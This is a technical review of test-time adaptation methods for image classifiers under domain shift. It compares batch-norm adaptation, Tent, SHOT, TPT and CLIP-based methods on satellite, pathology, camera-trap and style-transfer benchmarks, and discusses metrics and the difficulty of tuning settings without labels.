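Batch-norm adaptation lowered accuracy on FMoW from 52.9% to 51.8%, or about 240 more errors on 22,108 test images. Entropy minimization reduced that drop by 0.4 points. The drops were small, but all three methods were less accurate than the source model on all three datasets.

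The standard metric for FMoW is accuracy in the worst of the five regions. Koh and colleagues chose it because a model for satellite images should also work where data are scarce. In their own results, averaged over three networks, accuracy in the worst region was much lower than overall accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | Images from before 2013 | Images from 2016 and later | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
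| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| All regions | 59.7 | 53.0 | −6.7 |
| Worst region | 58.3 | 32.3 | −26.0 |

Africa was one of the two regions with the highest accuracy on the older images, but it had by far the lowest accuracy on the newer ones. A small number of training images cannot be the whole reason, because Oceania also has few and its accuracy fell much less.

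Rusak and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show how adaptation affected accuracy in Africa. The regional figures imply that Africa supplies a little over a tenth of the test images. If batch-norm adaptation had lowered accuracy there by 10 points and changed nothing elsewhere, overall accuracy would have fallen by just over 1 point, close to the loss they measured. A loss of 1.1 points in every region would give the same overall result. Accuracy in Africa could also have risen if the other regions lost slightly more. Methods that prepare a network for adaptation during training have been scored on more than one FMoW measure. For example, *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (2023) reports leads of 1.2 and 0.7 points over Meta-DMoE, an earlier method of this type.

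Batch-norm adaptation also looks poorly suited to the shift in FMoW. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually. If newer cameras were the main problem, it should have dropped suddenly when the satellite sensor WorldView-3 came into use in 2014. They suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions between 2002 and 2018, and they found that its mix of classes is very different, with fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. New means and variances can correct a change in colour or contrast, but they can't make a network recognise a new kind of building. Replacing the training statistics can also remove useful information when the classes in a batch differ from those in training. Consistent with this, the new statistics lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on familiar years and by between 1.1 and 1.6 points on later years.

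### Training on labelled and unlabelled images together

A developer who still has the original training data can combine them with unlabelled images from the new domain. This is not test-time adaptation, but it shows whether lack of access to the training data limits the simpler methods. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested this after adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. The update, WILDS 2.0, includes 600,030 patches from Camelyon17's test hospital and 173,208 satellite images from FMoW's test years, all separate from the images used for scoring. RxRx1 is not included because unlabelled data are not normally available for that task.

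They compared six methods of three kinds:

- CORAL and DANN push the network to produce similar features for labelled and unlabelled images. CORAL compares the means and covariances of the features. DANN trains a second network to tell the two groups apart and trains the first one to prevent this.
- Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student train on the model's own predictions. The first two produce new pseudo-labels for every batch. Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" network fully on the labelled data, lets it label the other images, and then trains a "student" on both sets.
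- SwAV first trains the network without any labels, by grouping images into clusters and requiring that altered copies of an image land in the same cluster. The network then learns the actual task from the labelled data.

All six trained on images with random alterations, such as changes to colour and contrast, so the fairest baseline is standard training with the same alterations.

| Method | Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | FMoW, accuracy in the worst region (%) |
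|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| Standard training with altered images | 82.0 | 34.8 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 |
| Standard training with labels for the extra images | not reported | 58.7 |

On Camelyon17, altering the training images raised accuracy by 11.2 points without any data from the new hospital. The changes in colour imitate differences in staining, which is further evidence that stain is the main problem. SwAV added another 9.4 points and reached 91.4%, the same accuracy as Tent with SGD in the experiment by Zhang, Shen and colleagues. The two experiments started from almost equally accurate networks (70.8% and 70.3%), so access to the training data brought no visible advantage on this dataset. SwAV needed about three days on four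 graphics processors for its first stage alone, while Tent made one pass over the test images.

On FMoW, Noisy Student and SwAV improved accuracy in the worst region by 3.0 and 1.5 points. The other four methods did worse than the baseline on both datasets. Lack of training data therefore explains at most a small part of why adaptation fails on FMoW. The images themselves are not the obstacle either. When Sagawa and colleagues gave the network the correct labels for the extra images, accuracy in the worst region rose to 58.7%, a gain of about 24 points over the baseline and eight times the largest gain without those labels.

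Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch did worse than Noisy Student because it updates its pseudo-labels constantly, before the network has learned the task well. Batch normalization may also have contributed. CORAL, DANN and Pseudo-Label normalized labelled and unlabelled images together in the same batches, and FixMatch did so for part of its data. Noisy Student and SwAV normalized the two groups separately. Shared statistics could hurt performance on a dataset where each hospital needs its own, but the experiments did not vary normalization independently of the rest of the method.

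Sagawa and colleagues also ran the methods on DomainNet, with labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches, to check that their implementations worked. FixMatch was by far the best, raising accuracy on sketches from 35.9% to 50.2%, while SwAV reached 38.2%. On Camelyon17, SwAV was the best and FixMatch scored 11 points below the baseline.

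## iWildCam, with animals at unseen camera traps

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a photograph when they detect heat or movement. In iWildCam, each camera is a domain, and the network must recognise animals at cameras that supplied none of its training images. In a 2022 experiment, batch-norm adaptation lowered macro F1 by 0.5 points, and Tent lowered it by 1.1 or 12.7 points, depending on the optimizer. New batch-norm statistics did not help as they did on Camelyon17, even though all the photographs from one camera show the same scene, much as all the slides from one Camelyon17 hospital have similar staining.

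### 182 classes, most of them rare

One of the 182 classes is "empty", for photographs without an animal, and it accounts for about 35% of the images. Ocellated turkeys make up 8%, great curassows 6% and impalas 4%. The ten most common classes, including "empty", cover almost 70% of the dataset. The number of images per camera also varies widely, from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194.

Koh and colleagues assigned the 323 cameras at random to training (243), validation (32) and testing (48). They also set aside images that the training cameras took on other days. Their source model is a ResNet-50, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

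| Cameras | Images | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cameras, other days | 8,154 | 75.7 | 47.0 |
| Validation cameras | 14,961 | 62.7 | 37.4 |
| Test cameras | 42,791 | 71.6 | 31.0 |

Accuracy fell by only 4.1 points from the training cameras to the test cameras, but macro F1 fell by 16.0. Part of this is because the sets contain different species and different shares of empty photographs, but Koh and colleagues consider the gap in macro F1 too large for these differences to explain fully.

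Backgrounds are a likely cause of the drop in accuracy at unseen cameras. A fixed camera always photographs the same scene, so a network can learn to recognise the scene instead of the animal. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites an experiment on 47,279 images from Parks Canada, in which the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones.

The labels also contain errors, so no method can reach a perfect score. The cameras take photographs in short bursts, and some ecologists give every frame in a burst the same label, even if the animal has already left.

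### How losing a few species lowers macro F1

For a single class, the F1 score can be written as

F1 = 2 · correct predictions / (images of the class + predictions of the class)

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs: 600 empty, 360 of impalas and 10 of each of four rare species. The model mistakes some empty photographs for impalas, and it labels any animal it misses as "empty". Before adaptation, it identifies six of the ten photographs of each rare species, so each species has an F1 score of 2 · 6 / (10 + 6) = 0.75, or 75 on a scale of 100. After adaptation, it no longer predicts two of those species but gets ten more empty photographs right.

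| Class | Images | Correct before | F1 before | Correct after | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 600 | 540 | 90.6 | 550 | 90.6 |
| Impala | 360 | 324 | 87.1 | 324 | 88.3 |
| Two rare species, each | 10 | 6 | 75.0 | 6 | 75.0 |
| Two other rare species, each | 10 | 6 | 75.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy (%) | | 88.8 | | 88.6 | |
| Macro F1 | | | 79.6 | | 54.8 |

Accuracy hardly changes, but macro F1 falls by almost 25 points. Koh and colleagues found something similar in their own experiments. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the domains where the network does worst, reached 72.7% accuracy on the test cameras, 1.1 points more than standard training, but its macro F1 was 23.9, 7.1 points less. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports that a method called Fish raised accuracy by about 1 point and lowered macro F1 by about the same amount.

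Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because endangered species are rare by definition and often the most important to monitor. However, a few images can change the score noticeably. Only 102 of the 182 classes appear in the test data, and 15 of those have fewer than five images. If a species has a single test image, one prediction can change macro F1 by almost a full point, compared with 0.002 points of accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) concludes that a model's performance can't be estimated well for many of the classes. Differences of about one point in macro F1 are therefore weak evidence on this dataset.

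### Batch-norm adaptation and Tent

Zhang, Shen and colleagues adapted the three ResNet-50 networks that Koh and colleagues had published. They used the same default settings as on PACS and Camelyon17, including batches of 128 images.

| Method | Macro F1 | Standard deviation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 31.0 | 1.3 | |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 30.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Tent with SGD | 29.9 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
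| Tent with Adam | 18.3 | 0.4 | −12.7 |
| Their own method, one labelled image per class | 31.8 | 1.0 | +0.8 |

The changes from batch-norm adaptation and from Tent with SGD are smaller than the spread between the source models, so the two methods may have no effect here. On Camelyon17, they raised accuracy by about 20 points.

Tent with Adam lowered macro F1 by 12.7 points. One pass over the test images takes 335 updates, about half as many as on Camelyon17, where Tent with Adam also did worse than no adaptation. The networks did not collapse to a single label, which would have left only one of the 102 classes with an F1 score above zero and macro F1 below 1. The loss could come from 26 species with an F1 score of 50 disappearing from the predictions, or from many more species each becoming somewhat harder to find. Macro F1 alone doesn't show which of these happened, or how many more photographs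 the adapted networks got wrong.

Labels brought little improvement either. Zhang, Shen and colleagues' own method gained 0.8 points with one labeled image per class, the only setting they tested, because so many species have fewer than five images. But this method also fits one set of statistics to all the test cameras together, so its small gain doesn't show how much labels from a single camera could help.

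In their first trials on iWildCam, Rusak and colleagues used entropy minimization and pseudo-labels and also found no improvement. They published no figures for these trials, so their result supports the one for Tent but does not make it more precise.

### Why camera traps looked suitable

Koh and colleagues named iWildCam as an example of a dataset suited to test-time adaptation. Images from the same camera share a location, background and angle, and people easily get used to a new camera. There are also too many cameras to train a separate model for each, so it is attractive to adjust a model quickly using a few unlabelled images.

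They also point to earlier work that used such shared features to improve performance considerably. In that work, the network stores features from each camera in a memory and uses them when it classifies a new image. The memory can provide information about both the background and the animals that often visit. Batch-norm adaptation instead subtracts what the camera's images have in common, which removes some information about the usual animals along with the background's influence.

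### The tie between cameras and species

How much information this removes depends on how closely each camera is tied to its species. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) counts the classes that appear at each of the 323 cameras. Half of the cameras have fewer than five, three quarters have no more than about ten, and the maximum is 24. A batch from a typical camera therefore contains few of the 182 classes, and its means and variances reflect those animals as well as the light and the vegetation.

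Koh and colleagues suspect that training encourages the source model to associate particular species with particular locations. If the background at a new camera resembles one from the training set, the model could then predict the wrong animal. Every photograph from that camera has the same background, so the model may give many of them the same wrong label. In the DomainNet example, entropy minimization made predictions on the bicycle infographics worse because many of the errors shared a wrong label, and it could fail in the same way on photographs from a single camera. The published scores don't show whether this happened.

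Irie and colleagues noticed that training methods designed to use domain labels had not consistently outperformed standard training. They suggest that the link between cameras and species may cause problems for such methods, but say this needs further analysis.

### Batches from one camera or from many

How the test images are grouped determines which of these problems an adaptation method faces. Zhang, Shen and colleagues treat iWildCam as two domains, one with all the training cameras and the other with all the test cameras. Rusak and colleagues blame their failures on mixed domains. Both groups therefore probably used batches with images from several cameras.

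In a fully shuffled batch of 128, each of the 48 test cameras contributes fewer than three images on average, so the new means mix many backgrounds and lighting conditions and fit none of the cameras well. Because Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, the average over many test cameras should also be close to the training average that the network has already stored. Replacing the stored statistics would then mostly add noise, which fits the small loss of 0.5 points. This also explains the contrast with Camelyon17, where the test set comes from one hospital and its difference from the training hospitals does not average out.

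If every batch came from one camera, the statistics would reflect that camera's background and light, but also its few species. Many cameras also have too few images for Tent. The median camera has 194, which make one batch of 128 and a second of 66. Since Tent's updates affect only later batches, its gradient steps could improve predictions on at most those last 66 images. If the model is not reset, its updates carry over to the next camera, which has a different background and animals.

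One published score suggests that keeping cameras separate is not enough by itself. ARM trains a network to adapt to batches from a single domain. *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* lists a macro F1 of 23.7 and an accuracy of 70.3% for ARM with batch normalization, compared with 31.0 and 71.6% for Koh and colleagues' source model. Because ARM also changes the training, this comparison does not isolate the effect of single-camera batches. A direct test would adapt the same networks twice, once with shuffled images and once camera by camera.

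### Validation cameras as a poor guide

The default settings may not have been the best for Tent, but better settings are hard to find without test labels. Researchers usually choose the settings that work best on the validation cameras instead, but Irie and colleagues showed that this is unreliable on iWildCam. From the same training runs, they kept the version of the network with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best validation macro F1.

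| Version chosen by | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| Validation macro F1 | 64.1 | 69.0 |

A 2.5-point advantage on the validation cameras became a 0.4-point disadvantage on the test cameras. Irie and colleagues attribute this to the two sets of cameras differing from each other as well as from the training cameras. Koh and colleagues' source model also scores differently on the two sets, with a higher macro F1 but a lower accuracy on the validation cameras than on the test cameras.

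Small training choices also matter about as much as the simple adaptation methods. When Irie and colleagues checked the network every 1,000 steps instead of once per pass over the training data, its best validation macro F1 rose from 36.2 to 38.3. This 2.1-point gain is larger than the loss from batch-norm adaptation or from Tent with SGD.

### TerraIncognita, with one location at a time

Researchers test each of TerraIncognita's four locations separately, which avoids the problem of mixed cameras. The cameras are in the south-western United States. *WildIng* (2026) describes the photographs as difficult because of dim light at night, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animals and animals very close to the lens.

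Two papers tested several adaptation methods on both PACS and TerraIncognita. *Towards Unified and Effective Domain Generalization* (2023) applied SHOT, T3A and TAST-BN to networks with standard training. TAST-BN is the batch-norm version of the nearest-neighbour method from *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information*. *Domain Generalization through the Lens of Angular Invariance* (2022) compared T3A with Tent-BN, a form of Tent.

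| Experiment | Method | PACS, accuracy (%) | TerraIncognita, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Unified and Effective Domain Generalization* | T3A | 83.9 | 40.2 |
| | SHOT | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| | TAST-BN | 89.2 | 39.4 |
| *Domain Generalization through the Lens of Angular Invariance* | T3A | 86.6 | 46.9 |
| | Tent-BN | 85.8 | 43.4 |

Relative to T3A, all the other methods did worse on the camera traps than on PACS. SHOT was level with T3A on PACS but 6.6 points behind on TerraIncognita. One likely reason is its diversity term, which favours equal class proportions, whereas a camera usually photographs some animals far more often than others. Tent-BN trailed T3A by 0.8 points on PACS and by 3.5 on TerraIncognita, where it was behind at all four locations. TAST-BN scored 14.8 points above T3A at one location but 1.6 to 9.0 points below it at the other three, and the standard deviation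 of its results within a location ranged from 2.9 to 7.5 points.

These figures compare the adaptation methods with each other, not with the source model, so even T3A may have lowered accuracy. The other methods performed worse than T3A even when all the images came from one location, which suggests that mixed cameras are not the only obstacle.

### Adapting to one camera over time

Jeon, Tian and colleagues show in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) that a single camera can be difficult to adapt to even with correct labels. They collected images from 546 camera traps, each with at least six months of data, and divided each camera's images into intervals of 30 days or more. After each interval, they trained the model on all the labelled images from that camera so far and tested it on the next interval. This is ordinary fine-tuning,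 not test-time adaptation, so it avoids wrong pseudo-labels, but the other difficulties remain.

Their source model was BioCLIP 2, which can recognise more than 800,000 species without further training. They gave it a list of the species expected at each camera and averaged its accuracy over the species, so rare ones counted as much as common ones. This average exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

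For a closer study, they chose 20 cameras that covered a wide range of initial accuracy.

| Model | Labelled images used | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | None | 75.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning | All earlier intervals | 53.2 |
| Improved fine-tuning | All earlier intervals | 82.2 |
| Improved fine-tuning | All intervals, including later ones | 90.4 |

Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy at every one of the 20 cameras, by 22.6 points on average. Jeon and colleagues identify class imbalance as one of the two main causes. Across all 546 cameras, the two most common species make up about 71% of a camera's images on average, and the two rarest have only about 49 images between them. Imbalance lowers accuracy even without change over time. When the training data included images from every interval, standard fine-tuning still did worse than the source model at 214 cameras,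 about 40% of the total.

The improved version uses a loss that corrects for the number of training images per species, and it trains only a small set of added parameters. In tests on 20 cameras, each change alone gained less than 1 point over standard fine-tuning, but the two together helped much more. The combination improved on the source model at 15 of the 20 cameras in the table, with the largest gains where BioCLIP 2 was weakest at first. The correction requires the number of training images per species, which a test-time method has to estimate from its own predictions.

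The other main cause is change at the camera itself. Vegetation, weather, light and the animals present all vary from month to month. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in animals by adding up the absolute differences in each species' share of the images between one interval and the next, then averaging the totals. If one species falls from 70% to 40% of the images and another rises from 30% to 60%, the total is 0.6. Their two example cameras had averages of 0.77 and 0.12. Statistics or parameters fitted to one month can therefore be out of date by the next, even though the camera has not moved.

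Adapting on too little data can also give lower accuracy than not adapting. At eight cameras that ran for more than a year, the source model averaged 76.2% accuracy. With improved fine-tuning on the first quarter of the intervals, accuracy on later images fell to 73.1%, while using half of the intervals raised it to 77.8%.

Jeon and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidence could show when adaptation is necessary. BioCLIP 2 tended to be more confident at cameras where it was more accurate, but many cameras did not follow this pattern. Using confidence to decide whether to update the model after a given interval worked about as well as guessing at random.

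## CLIP and similar models on the same datasets

BioCLIP 2, the model in the camera-trap study above, is a specialised model related to CLIP, which learns from captioned images rather than a fixed list of classes. CLIP therefore needs no training on PACS or Office-Home. In most experiments, it correctly classifies about 96% of PACS images and 82% of Office-Home images before any adaptation, far more than the ResNets in the earlier sections. Adapting it to the test images usually adds less than 3 percentage points on either dataset. Tent adds 1 point or less on average and still lowers accuracy on some kinds of images.

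### Classifying an image by comparing it with text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn an image or a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training on 400 million pairs of images and captions taught them to give an image and its own caption similar vectors. To classify images, a user writes one sentence per class, called a prompt, such as "a photo of a dog". The vector of that sentence serves as the prototype of the class, and CLIP predicts the class whose prototype is most similar to the image:

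p(c) = exp(s · cos(z, t_c)) / Σ exp(s · cos(z, t_k)), summed over all classes k

Here z is the image's vector, t_c is the prototype of class c, cos is the cosine similarity, and s is a scale that CLIP learned in training. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 with "dog", 0.25 with "horse" and 0.22 with "house". With a scale of 100, the probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Halving the scale makes them more even, at 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, but leaves the order unchanged.

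The source model in this section is CLIP as released, and its score without adaptation is usually called zero-shot accuracy.

### What adaptation can change

Most of these experiments use CLIP with a ViT-B/16, whose layer normalization computes its statistics from each image and stores no averages, so batch-norm adaptation has nothing to replace. (CLIP's ResNet versions do have batch normalization.)

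Tent can still update the scale and shift parameters, which make up less than 0.05% of the image encoder according to *Ramen*.

Another option is to adapt the prompt. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) replaces the words around the class name with trainable vectors. It makes several dozen altered copies of one test image, keeps those with confident predictions, and adjusts the vectors to lower the entropy of their average prediction. It then classifies the image and resets the prompt. This is slow. *COLA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured 108 milliseconds per image with TPT, compared with 1.9 without adaptation.

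Other methods keep both encoders and the prompt fixed and change only the last step of the calculation, by moving the prototypes, rescaling the scores or favouring classes that seem common in the test data.

### One pass over four datasets

Kim (2025), in *Ultra-Light Test-Time Adaptation for Vision–Language Models*, does all three. The method, UL-TTA, adds a term for the estimated share π of each class:

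score(c) = s · cos(z, t_c) + log π_c

In the example above, "dog" leads "horse" by 2 points. If the method estimates that 60% of the test images are horses and 5% are dogs, the new term raises "horse" relative to "dog" by log(0.60 / 0.05) ≈ 2.5 points, and the prediction changes to "horse". A cap limits how far the estimated shares can move from equal proportions.

UL-TTA learns only from the more confident half of its predictions and updates after every 64 accepted images. Each update moves each prototype a tenth of the way towards a weighted average of the original text vector and the image vectors that seem to belong to the class. The text counts as much as one image, so after nine images it makes up a tenth of the average. Like T3A, UL-TTA doesn't require gradients.

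Kim tested UL-TTA with a ViT-B/16, running each dataset through the model once in a fixed order. Kim used the same UL-TTA settings for every dataset but tuned the other methods within their recommended ranges. One of these, FreeTTA, also estimates how the images of each class spread around their centre.

| Dataset | Source model, accuracy (%) | Tent (points) | FreeTTA (points) | UL-TTA (points) |
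|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 89.1 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Office-Home | 78.4 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| DomainNet | 55.4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | +4.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.0 | +1.4 | +3.1 | +4.3 |

All three methods gained more on the two datasets with low initial accuracy. UL-TTA gained 4.7 points on DomainNet, which the paper's summary incorrectly reports as its average gain. The average over the six datasets with published scores (these four and two variants of ImageNet) is 3.3 points. Freezing either the prototypes or the class shares lowered accuracy on DomainNet by less than 1 point, so no single part of the method accounts for the improvement there.

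The unadapted scores are a bigger problem. Two other groups measured 96.1% on PACS with the same version of CLIP, 7 points above Kim's figure and almost 5 above the 91.3% that UL-TTA reaches after adaptation. Averaging over images instead of styles would explain only about 1.5 of the 7 points. On Office-Home, UL-TTA's 81.0% after adaptation is also below the 82.5% that others report without it. Less suitable prompts could explain the low unadapted scores, and adaptation may then have recovered accuracy that better prompts would have provided without it.

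On TerraIncognita, the difference is reversed. *SHED* (2026) reports an average of 33.4% without adaptation, with 51.2% at one location and 23.4% at another. Kim's version of the dataset has 16,584 images instead of the usual 24,788, so the two scores probably come from different sets of images.

### PACS and Office-Home by style

In *CLIPTTA*, Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025) give results for each style, which show where the small average gains come from. They adapted a ViT-B/16 on batches of 128 images, with ten updates per batch, and kept the updated weights from one batch to the next. CLIPTTA is their own method, and ETA is EATA without the part that keeps the weights near their original values.

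| Style | Source model, accuracy (%) | Tent (points) | ETA (points) | TPT (points) | CLIPTTA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photo | 99.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| PACS: art | 97.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| PACS: cartoon | 99.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −5.2 | +0.2 |
| PACS: sketch | 88.1 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| Office-Home: art | 83.2 | +0.9 | +1.1 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Office-Home: clip art | 68.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 | −1.7 | +2.7 |
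| Office-Home: product | 89.1 | +0.9 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| Office-Home: real world | 89.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 | −0.6 | +1.2 |

On PACS, three of the four styles leave almost no room for improvement, and most of the gain comes from sketches. On Office-Home, ETA and CLIPTTA gained most on clip art, the style with the lowest initial accuracy.

CLIP's high initial accuracy leaves less room for improvement, so the share of errors removed is a fairer comparison with the ResNets than the gain in points. On Office-Home, Tent removed about 5% of CLIP's errors, the same share as for the ResNet-50 of Yu and colleagues. On PACS, it removed 13%, compared with about 20% for ResNets trained on three styles.

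CLIPTTA is meant to reinforce fewer wrong predictions than entropy minimization does. It gives each image in the batch a caption with its predicted class, then makes each image's match with these captions more definite. A wrongly labelled image can therefore move towards the caption of a similar image. If the model predicts "dog" for the whole batch, all captions are identical and match every image equally well, so the gradient vanishes, whereas Tent can keep pushing the model towards that class.

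Two groups got different results with TPT. Lafon and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on all eight styles. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy from 96.1% to 96.5% on PACS and from 82.6% to 83.3% on Office-Home, although it lowered accuracy on product images by 1.7 points. Both groups used the same version of CLIP and got nearly the same scores without adaptation, so the source model can't explain the disagreement.

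### Gains from a high starting point

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also adapted two versions of CLIP with the same offline method, COLA, which trains a small added module on pseudo-labels for 15 passes over the test images. Comparing the two versions tests more directly whether a better model gains less from adaptation.

| Dataset | ResNet-101, unadapted (%) | COLA (points) | ViT-B/16, unadapted (%) | COLA (points) |
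|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 94.8 | +2.4 | 96.1 | +1.9 |
| Office-Home | 76.2 | +2.8 | 82.6 | +2.5 |
| DomainNet-126 | 76.1 | +5.0 | 84.8 | +2.2 |

The more accurate model gained less on every dataset, though the difference is clear only on DomainNet-126. The same paper lists a lower average for SHOT or AdaContrast than for unadapted CLIP in 10 of 12 comparisons on these three datasets. Most of the networks adapted with SHOT or AdaContrast didn't start from CLIP's weights, so these comparisons don't measure how either method affects CLIP.

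Lafon and Zhang and their colleagues were all promoting their own methods, but two benchmarks that don't propose a method found a similar pattern. These benchmarks use variants of ImageNet and datasets with closely related classes, such as car models, rather than any of the datasets in the tables above. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods that adapt to one image at a time. On ten mostly specialised datasets, six of the seven improved the average accuracy of a CLIP ResNet-50, which started at 55.8%, by up to 2.0 points. With SigLIP, a similar model that started at 73.9%, only TPT improved the average, by 0.2 points, and one method lowered it by 5 points. The two models also differ in architecture and training, so initial accuracy may not be the only cause of the difference. But SigLIP also gained more where it started lower. It gained up to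 16.8 points on ImageNet-A, where it started at 45.1%, and at most 2.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions on which it started at 89.3%.

However, a low starting point does not guarantee a gain. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods on a ViT-B/16. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, where CLIP started at 25.5%, the best method gained 5.4 points, TPT gained nothing, and two methods fell below 5%. No type of method was best for every kind of shift.

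An analysis in *Ramen* suggests one reason why entropy minimization changes an accurate model so little. For two classes and uncorrelated features, one update increases the weight of feature h in proportion to

(t₁ₕ − t₀ₕ)² · average over the images of p₀ · p₁ · vₕ²

The first factor measures how much the two text prototypes differ in this feature. In the second factor, vₕ is the feature's value in an image, and p₀ and p₁ are the predicted probabilities of the two classes. The product p₀p₁ is 0.25 for an evenly split prediction and 0.0099 for a 99% to 1% prediction, so an image with an evenly split prediction has about 25 times the influence. When CLIP is confident about nearly every image, as is likely for the photographs in PACS, the images contribute little to the update.

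### Where entropy minimization still loses accuracy

In the experiment by Lafon and colleagues, Tent lowered CLIP's accuracy on only one of the eight styles in PACS and Office-Home. Accuracy on the PACS photographs fell by 0.1 points, or about two images.

Lafon and colleagues measured clearer losses on other datasets. On VisDA-C, which has computer-generated images and real photographs of the same 12 classes, Tent raised accuracy by 6.0 points on the generated images and lowered it by 1.4 points on the photographs. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has 1,000 classes, Tent lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 43.7%. Huang and colleagues measured 46.1% for the same unadapted model, so the true loss may be closer to 2 points than to 4. On ImageNet-C, Tent lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 17.6%, although it had more than doubled a ResNet-50's accuracy on the same benchmark.

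Tent thus improves CLIP's accuracy on the PACS sketches but lowers it on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP starts at 88% on the PACS sketches and below 50% on ImageNet-Sketch, so many more of the predictions that Tent reinforces on ImageNet-Sketch are wrong. But Tent also gained 3.5 points on ImageNet-A, where CLIP starts at 47.8%, so initial accuracy alone doesn't predict whether Tent will help.

### Styles that CLIP may have seen before

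Sketches are a new style for a ResNet trained only on photographs, but they may not be for CLIP, whose captioned training images come from the web and may include many sketches, paintings and pieces of clip art. CLIP's high accuracy on PACS therefore doesn't prove that it can handle an unseen style, and a small gain from adaptation may only mean that there was little shift left to correct.

A clean test of generalization to drawings needs a model that has never seen any. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trains a classifier to sort LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, into natural images and renditions, so that CLIP can be trained on one group and tested on the other.

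The prompts can also describe the test domain. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) includes prompts such as "a clipart of a {class}" when it tests CLIP on DomainNet. Writing such a prompt requires knowing the style beforehand, whereas ordinary test-time adaptation has to infer it from the images.

Quickdraw, the doodle style of DomainNet, is the most likely exception. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) interprets CLIP's low accuracy there as a sign that doodles differ greatly from its training data. *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (2024) used prompts that name the style and trained a ViT-B/16 on the model's own pseudo-labels for five passes over unlabelled DomainNet images. Quickdraw was the only style that did not improve, going from 17.7% to 17.6%, while four others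 gained between 1.7 and 5.6 points.

CLIP's advantage is also much smaller outside the style datasets. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes CLIP's accuracy without adaptation as notably low on the WILDS datasets, including iWildCam, Camelyon17 and FMoW. Web captions rarely indicate whether a patch of lymph node contains a tumour, so the low accuracy on Camelyon17 may be due to the task itself as much as to the shift between hospitals.

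## How far the choice of settings explains the results

Every method in the earlier sections has settings, such as the learning rate, and some of the poor results could come from choosing them badly rather than from the methods. The evidence supports this explanation for the largest losses, such as those of Tent with the Adam optimizer. It supports it much less for Tent's small gains on Office-Home and its loss on FMoW, both of which persisted after careful tuning.

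### Why tuning is hard without labels

Developers normally try several settings on labelled validation images and keep the best. In test-time adaptation, the new domain has no labels, and the settings that suit an older domain may not suit the new one. Zhao and colleagues found that 11 published methods had between one and six settings each, with two for Tent and six for SHOT.

Online adaptation adds a second difficulty because each update changes the model used on all later batches. The effect of a learning rate therefore depends on how many batches came before. A rate that looks good on the first ten batches may have severely degraded the model by the hundredth.

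Zhao and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of update steps per batch on CIFAR-10-C, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100-C, using images with Gaussian noise. Bad combinations lowered accuracy by up to 59.2% for Tent and 64.4% for SHOT (probably percentage points). The changes were smaller at a fairly low learning rate, where extra steps per batch first raised SHOT's accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, but further steps lowered it to 68.4%.

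### Tuning with the true labels

For the TTAB benchmark, Zhao and colleagues estimated the best case by using the true test labels to choose settings. They let the method take up to 50 steps on each batch, or 25 on large datasets, then used the labels to pick the step after which the model classified that batch best. In one version, they reset the model to its original state after every batch, so no batch could harm another, but the model also learned nothing from earlier batches. In the other, the model kept its updates from one batch to the next.

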